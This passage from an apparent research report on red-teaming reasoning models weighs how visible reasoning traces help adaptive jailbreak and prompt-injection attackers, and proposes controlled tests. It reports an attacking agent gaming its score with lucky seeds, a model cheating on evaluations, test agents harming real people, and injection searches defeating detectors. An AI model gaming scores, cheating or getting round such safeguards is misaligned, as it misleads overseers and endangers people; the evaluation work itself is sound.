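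The weights and the computing budget were the same in each case. A tester who used the best published algorithm would have concluded that the model caught more than half of the requests, but it caught a fifth when attacked with a better algorithm. The agents had mostly recombined ideas from existing attacks, so an even better algorithm may well exist. Late in one run, an agent began to game its score on the single request it was practicing on, for example by searching for lucky random seeds. This improved the score but made the attack no better on new requests.

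An empty trace is one term in the sum over traces. The attack made that term large, which proves that the model is vulnerable but does not show how often it would have been fooled if it had reasoned. A service that rejected any verdict given without reasoning might stop this attack, and the attacker would then have to target another trace.

Kim and colleagues' attack likewise tried to replace the reasoning with something else. Zaremba and colleagues included full traces in their objective, but they sampled those traces in advance. None of these three attacks estimated the second sum in the gradient, which captures how the prompt affects which trace the model writes. In the two-trace example, almost all of the danger comes from the unsafe trace. An attacker who ignores the second sum has no direct way to make the model write that trace more often.

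## How should a test separate robustness from missing feedback?

A tester can learn how much hiding the trace adds to a model's apparent robustness by running the same attack with the trace visible and with it hidden. The comparison is informative only if the attacker can make good use of a trace, because an attacker who can't may fail either way.

### What each level of access adds

| Access | What the tester receives | What it adds to a test |
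|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Final answers and visible actions | Failures that an outsider could cause |
| Summary | A short account of the reasoning | Roughly the position of a customer of the large APIs |
| Full trace | Everything the model wrote before answering | Leaks that never reach the answer, and clues to why an attempt failed |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write each token | Measurements of rare outcomes, and a graded score for each attempt |
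| Weights | The model itself | Gradients, internal activations and the option of retraining |

Token probabilities reveal changes too small to show up in a few answers. Suppose a model begins its answer by agreeing to a harmful request once in 1,000 tries. A tester who sees only answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of observing this, while one who sees the probabilities can read the 0.1% directly. The tester with probabilities can also tell when new wording raises the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, even though both the old and new prompts nearly always fail. In a reasoning model, these probabilities apply only to the trace that came before the answer.

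The case for giving testers more than a model's answers predates the dispute over traces. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries can prove a failure exists, but no finite number of them can guarantee its absence without further assumptions. With the weights, an auditor can also retrain the model on a few examples to check whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible, because a jailbreak found through ordinary access is a real weakness, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model would resist attackers who know more.

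Definitions of "black-box" access differ on whether the tester can read raw reasoning traces. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include them, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts them as gray-box access, meaning a partial view of the system's workings. A report of a "black-box" test should therefore state exactly what the attacker saw.

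Testers should also state which safeguards were switched on. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full production safeguards refused the requests in a test about evading biological screening, but an early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Someone who tested only the complete system might have credited the model with protection that came from the classifiers. Similarly, testers who never test a model with its reasoning traces visible can credit it with protection that came from hiding them.

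### Changing only what the attacker sees

In a controlled experiment, the tester keeps the target model, safeguards, attack goals, attacker and query budget the same, and changes only whether the attacker receives the trace. The attacker might be a language model that proposes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. When the trace is hidden, the attacker still gets whatever a customer would get, such as a summary and a token count. The target model writes a trace in both conditions, and the tester saves all the traces.

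The attacker that sees the trace and the one that doesn't need equal preparation. An attacker instructed to study the trace will be at a disadvantage when there is none, which would exaggerate the trace's value. Each run should also start without any memory of the others, since an attacker could otherwise use what it learned from traces in runs where they are hidden.

A third condition could give the attacker genuine traces from unrelated attempts. If these help as much as the matching traces, the attacker is probably learning how the model tends to reason, as in H-CoT, the attack built from displayed reasoning. If only the matching traces help, the attacker is learning why a particular attempt failed.

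The tester should score answers and traces separately, both when the attacker can see the trace and when it is hidden, and count harmful tool calls with the answers. The value of feedback is the difference between the two conditions in successful attacks on answers and tool calls. If the tester included secrets leaked in the trace in that score, a visible trace would look harmful even if it never helped the attacker improve a prompt.

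For image defenses, Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting attack success against how much the attacker may change the picture. For language models, the plot would show attack success against the number of queries. If the tester records the query at which the attack first achieves each goal, one long run gives the success rate at every smaller budget. However, an attacker who knows he has only 1,000 queries may search differently from one with 100,000, so it is better to test the most important budgets in separate runs.

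### A worked example with invented numbers

The results in this example are invented. A tester tries 200 harmful goals in each condition and gets these success rates, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Queries per goal | Trace hidden | Trace visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% (3–9%) | 40% (33–47%) |
| 10,000 | 18% (13–24%) | 42% (35–49%) |
| 100,000 | 38% (32–45%) | 43% (36–50%) |

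At 1,000 queries, showing the trace raises attack success by 35 percentage points, with an interval of about 28 to 42 points. A company that tested only with hidden traces and 1,000 queries would greatly overestimate its model's robustness.

The attacker without the trace does about as well with 100,000 queries as the attacker with the trace does with 1,000, so hiding the trace made the search roughly 100 times longer for the attacker without it. This comparison is approximate because the interval for the difference between their success rates (38% and 40%) runs from about −12 to +8 percentage points.

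If both success rates instead stay near 5% at every budget, the model has resisted these attackers with and without the feedback. With 200 goals per condition, the confidence interval for the difference is about 4 percentage points either way, so the trace might still have helped the attackers a little. The tester would need about 430 goals per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Two or three dozen would usually be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 40%.

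The results might also stay at 5% without the trace and 40% with it, even at 100,000 queries. Hiding the trace would then have protected the model from these attackers throughout the tested range. The model would still be vulnerable, because the attacker with the trace found prompts that work.

### What could make the results misleading

The confidence intervals above assume that the goals are independent, but one jailbreak may work on many similar requests. If goals come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of goals is roughly

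n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.2 within groups, 200 goals in groups of 20 give about as much precision as 42 independent goals. The interval around a measured rate of 40% then widens from about 7 percentage points on either side to about 15. Search results also vary by chance, so the tester should repeat the search from different starting points. Nasr and colleagues found high variance between runs of their automated search.

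Grading errors matter more as the query budget grows. Suppose an automated grader wrongly counts one harmless answer in 10,000 as a successful attack. The chance of at least one false success is about 10% over 1,000 queries and more than 99.9% over 100,000. The measured success rate would climb toward 100% whether the trace was visible or hidden, even if no attack had worked, and the tester might conclude that hiding the trace had only delayed the attackers.

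A person should therefore check each apparent success, as Nasr and colleagues did. The tester should also resend the successful prompt, perhaps 20 times, to estimate s(x), the probability that it works. A prompt that worked once in 100,000 tries may already have given the attacker harmful information, but other people can't easily use it as a jailbreak.

Even with careful grading, the factor of 100 in the example applies only to one attacker and one set of goals. A better attacker might need far fewer queries without the trace. Failure on the remaining 60% of goals does not prove that no prompt would work for them. Low success in both conditions does not prove robustness either, because a better attacker might use the same traces more effectively. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to show that someone can bypass a defense, but a defender has to show that no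 attack can succeed.

### Warning signs for attacks on reasoning models

Like the five warning signs from image research, the following checks look for results that a competent attack should not produce.

An attacker should never do worse when he can see the trace, because he could ignore it. If he does, the trace has probably distracted or misled him, or the difference is due to chance. The tester should then count a goal as broken if the attack succeeded on it either with or without the trace. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same goal-by-goal approach for images. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of goals but never on the same ones, an attacker who tries both will succeed on 60%.

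When an attack's success rate stops rising with more queries, the attack method may no longer be producing new approaches. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues could use 800 queries, but its success rate usually leveled off after 100 to 200. In a comparison of 29 scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them, so working attacks existed where the search had failed.

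As another check, the tester can send the original harmful request 1,000 times unchanged and try some published jailbreaks. If these simple methods succeed where the adaptive attack fails, the adaptive attack needs improvement, since it could have started with them.

Carlini and colleagues advise trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. The tester could also apply this advice by training a copy of the model to drop its refusals under an unusual condition and to mention that condition in its traces. An attacker who can use traces should find this weakness much sooner when the traces are visible. If he doesn't, his failure to benefit from the real model's traces means little.

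Finally, the tester should retry the prompts found with the trace visible, this time with the trace hidden. They should work equally often, because displaying the trace doesn't change s(x). A clear difference would mean something else had changed too, such as the model version or the safeguards.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong, just as Popovic and colleagues found for the original signs.

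### What adaptive tests measure now

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether defenses could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some cases, generous feedback. Four of the defenses were detectors that flag prompt injections. The automated search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The results show that working injections existed, but not how long an outsider, who might not see those scores, would have taken to find them.

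The team also had another language model read the target's output during the search and rate each attempt from 1 to 10, rather than simply marking it pass or fail.

Their work includes one comparison close to the experiment described here, though it concerns knowledge of a defense instead of traces. The defense, MELON, runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags the call as caused by an injection. Against an agent based on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how MELON worked and 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy provided some protection but did not stop most attacks.

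The search also worked on models without added defenses. The standard injection from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Successful searches took a median of 58 queries.

Nasr and colleagues let participants in their human competition watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. Together, the participants had a perfect score in the 29 scenarios. Seeing the reasoning may have helped, but so may having more than 500 participants, and no comparison group worked without the reasoning, so the competition can't separate the two effects. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, only one, who scored 75%, beat the automated search.

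The competition also shows that results can mislead when participants choose their own attempts. Adding a defense called Spotlighting to Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to make it less secure, because the share of successful submissions rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. But the scoring rewarded people for shortening prompts that already worked, so repeated successes may have inflated the rate. To isolate the effect of traces, researchers should assign the goals and query budgets, and stop counting attempts after the first success on each goal.

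### Who has been allowed to read traces

Outside evaluators got access to raw traces in 2026, but mainly to study other risks. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a research nonprofit, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw traces. METR used this access to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission.

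OpenAI later gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol with its raw traces, and to a version with its safeguards removed. METR (2026) used this access to measure the model's ability on software tasks. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent misbehaving by reading its actions and reasoning are weakening. This matters for overseeing agents, but a trace that helps a monitor recognize bad behavior will not necessarily help an attacker improve a prompt.

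OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides the work the same way. It covers jailbreaks and prompt injections in a chapter on robustness, and AISI's evaluations in the chapters on alignment and monitorability. The jailbreak tests include a static set and multi-turn conversations. Access to traces could matter in the conversations if the attacker adapts to the model's replies.

No outside evaluator appears to have published a jailbreak or injection test of a commercial model both with and without access to its reasoning traces. The clearest example of an injection test that uses the traces is OpenAI's internal automated attacker for its Atlas browser agent.

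The form of access also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that trials of trace access tend to be short and narrow, and that companies may share a fixed set of examples instead of the trace for every query. These examples can help an evaluator understand how a model reasons, but an adaptive attacker needs the trace of the attempt they have just made.

### How providers could allow the test

Providers have reasons to limit access besides avoiding embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers could leak trade secrets or details of how to get around safeguards. Even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Supporting an evaluation also takes staff time and may delay a release.

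Testers can create risks of their own. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after agents it was testing took action against real people. It resumed most of its work after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring of its tests, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

The comparison of visible and hidden traces is easier to protect than many other evaluations, because the traces never have to leave the provider's servers. The automated attacker can run there and read them, while the outside team receives only query counts and scores. Casper and colleagues describe a suitable arrangement, in which auditors develop tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one. The team would still need to inspect some answers and traces to check the grading, but it could do this in a secure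 room at the company.

Inspectors in other fields already work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 experts to inspect nuclear facilities on site. Temporary accounts, access logs and confidentiality agreements reduce the risk further. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, since AI companies regularly hire from one another.

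Time is harder to provide. If each query takes ten seconds and depends on the previous reply, 100,000 queries take nearly 12 days. An attacker can pursue many goals at once, but the queries within each search must run in order. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. A week would be enough for the 1,000-query comparison but not for the 100,000-query one.

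The provider and the tester should agree in advance on how the test data will be used. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. If a company trains its model on the attacks from the first test and the tester reuses them, the model may look more robust than it is against new attacks.

They should also agree to publish the results for both conditions, whatever they are. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the four companies in METR's exercise had the right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information. If companies can leave after seeing bad results, the published results will tend to be good ones.

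All of this depends on the companies' cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand access to models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that two of AISI's main partners might stop providing new models for testing. Researchers can run the comparison without permission on an open-weight model by hiding its trace from the attacker, but the result may not hold for the commercial models whose traces are hidden.
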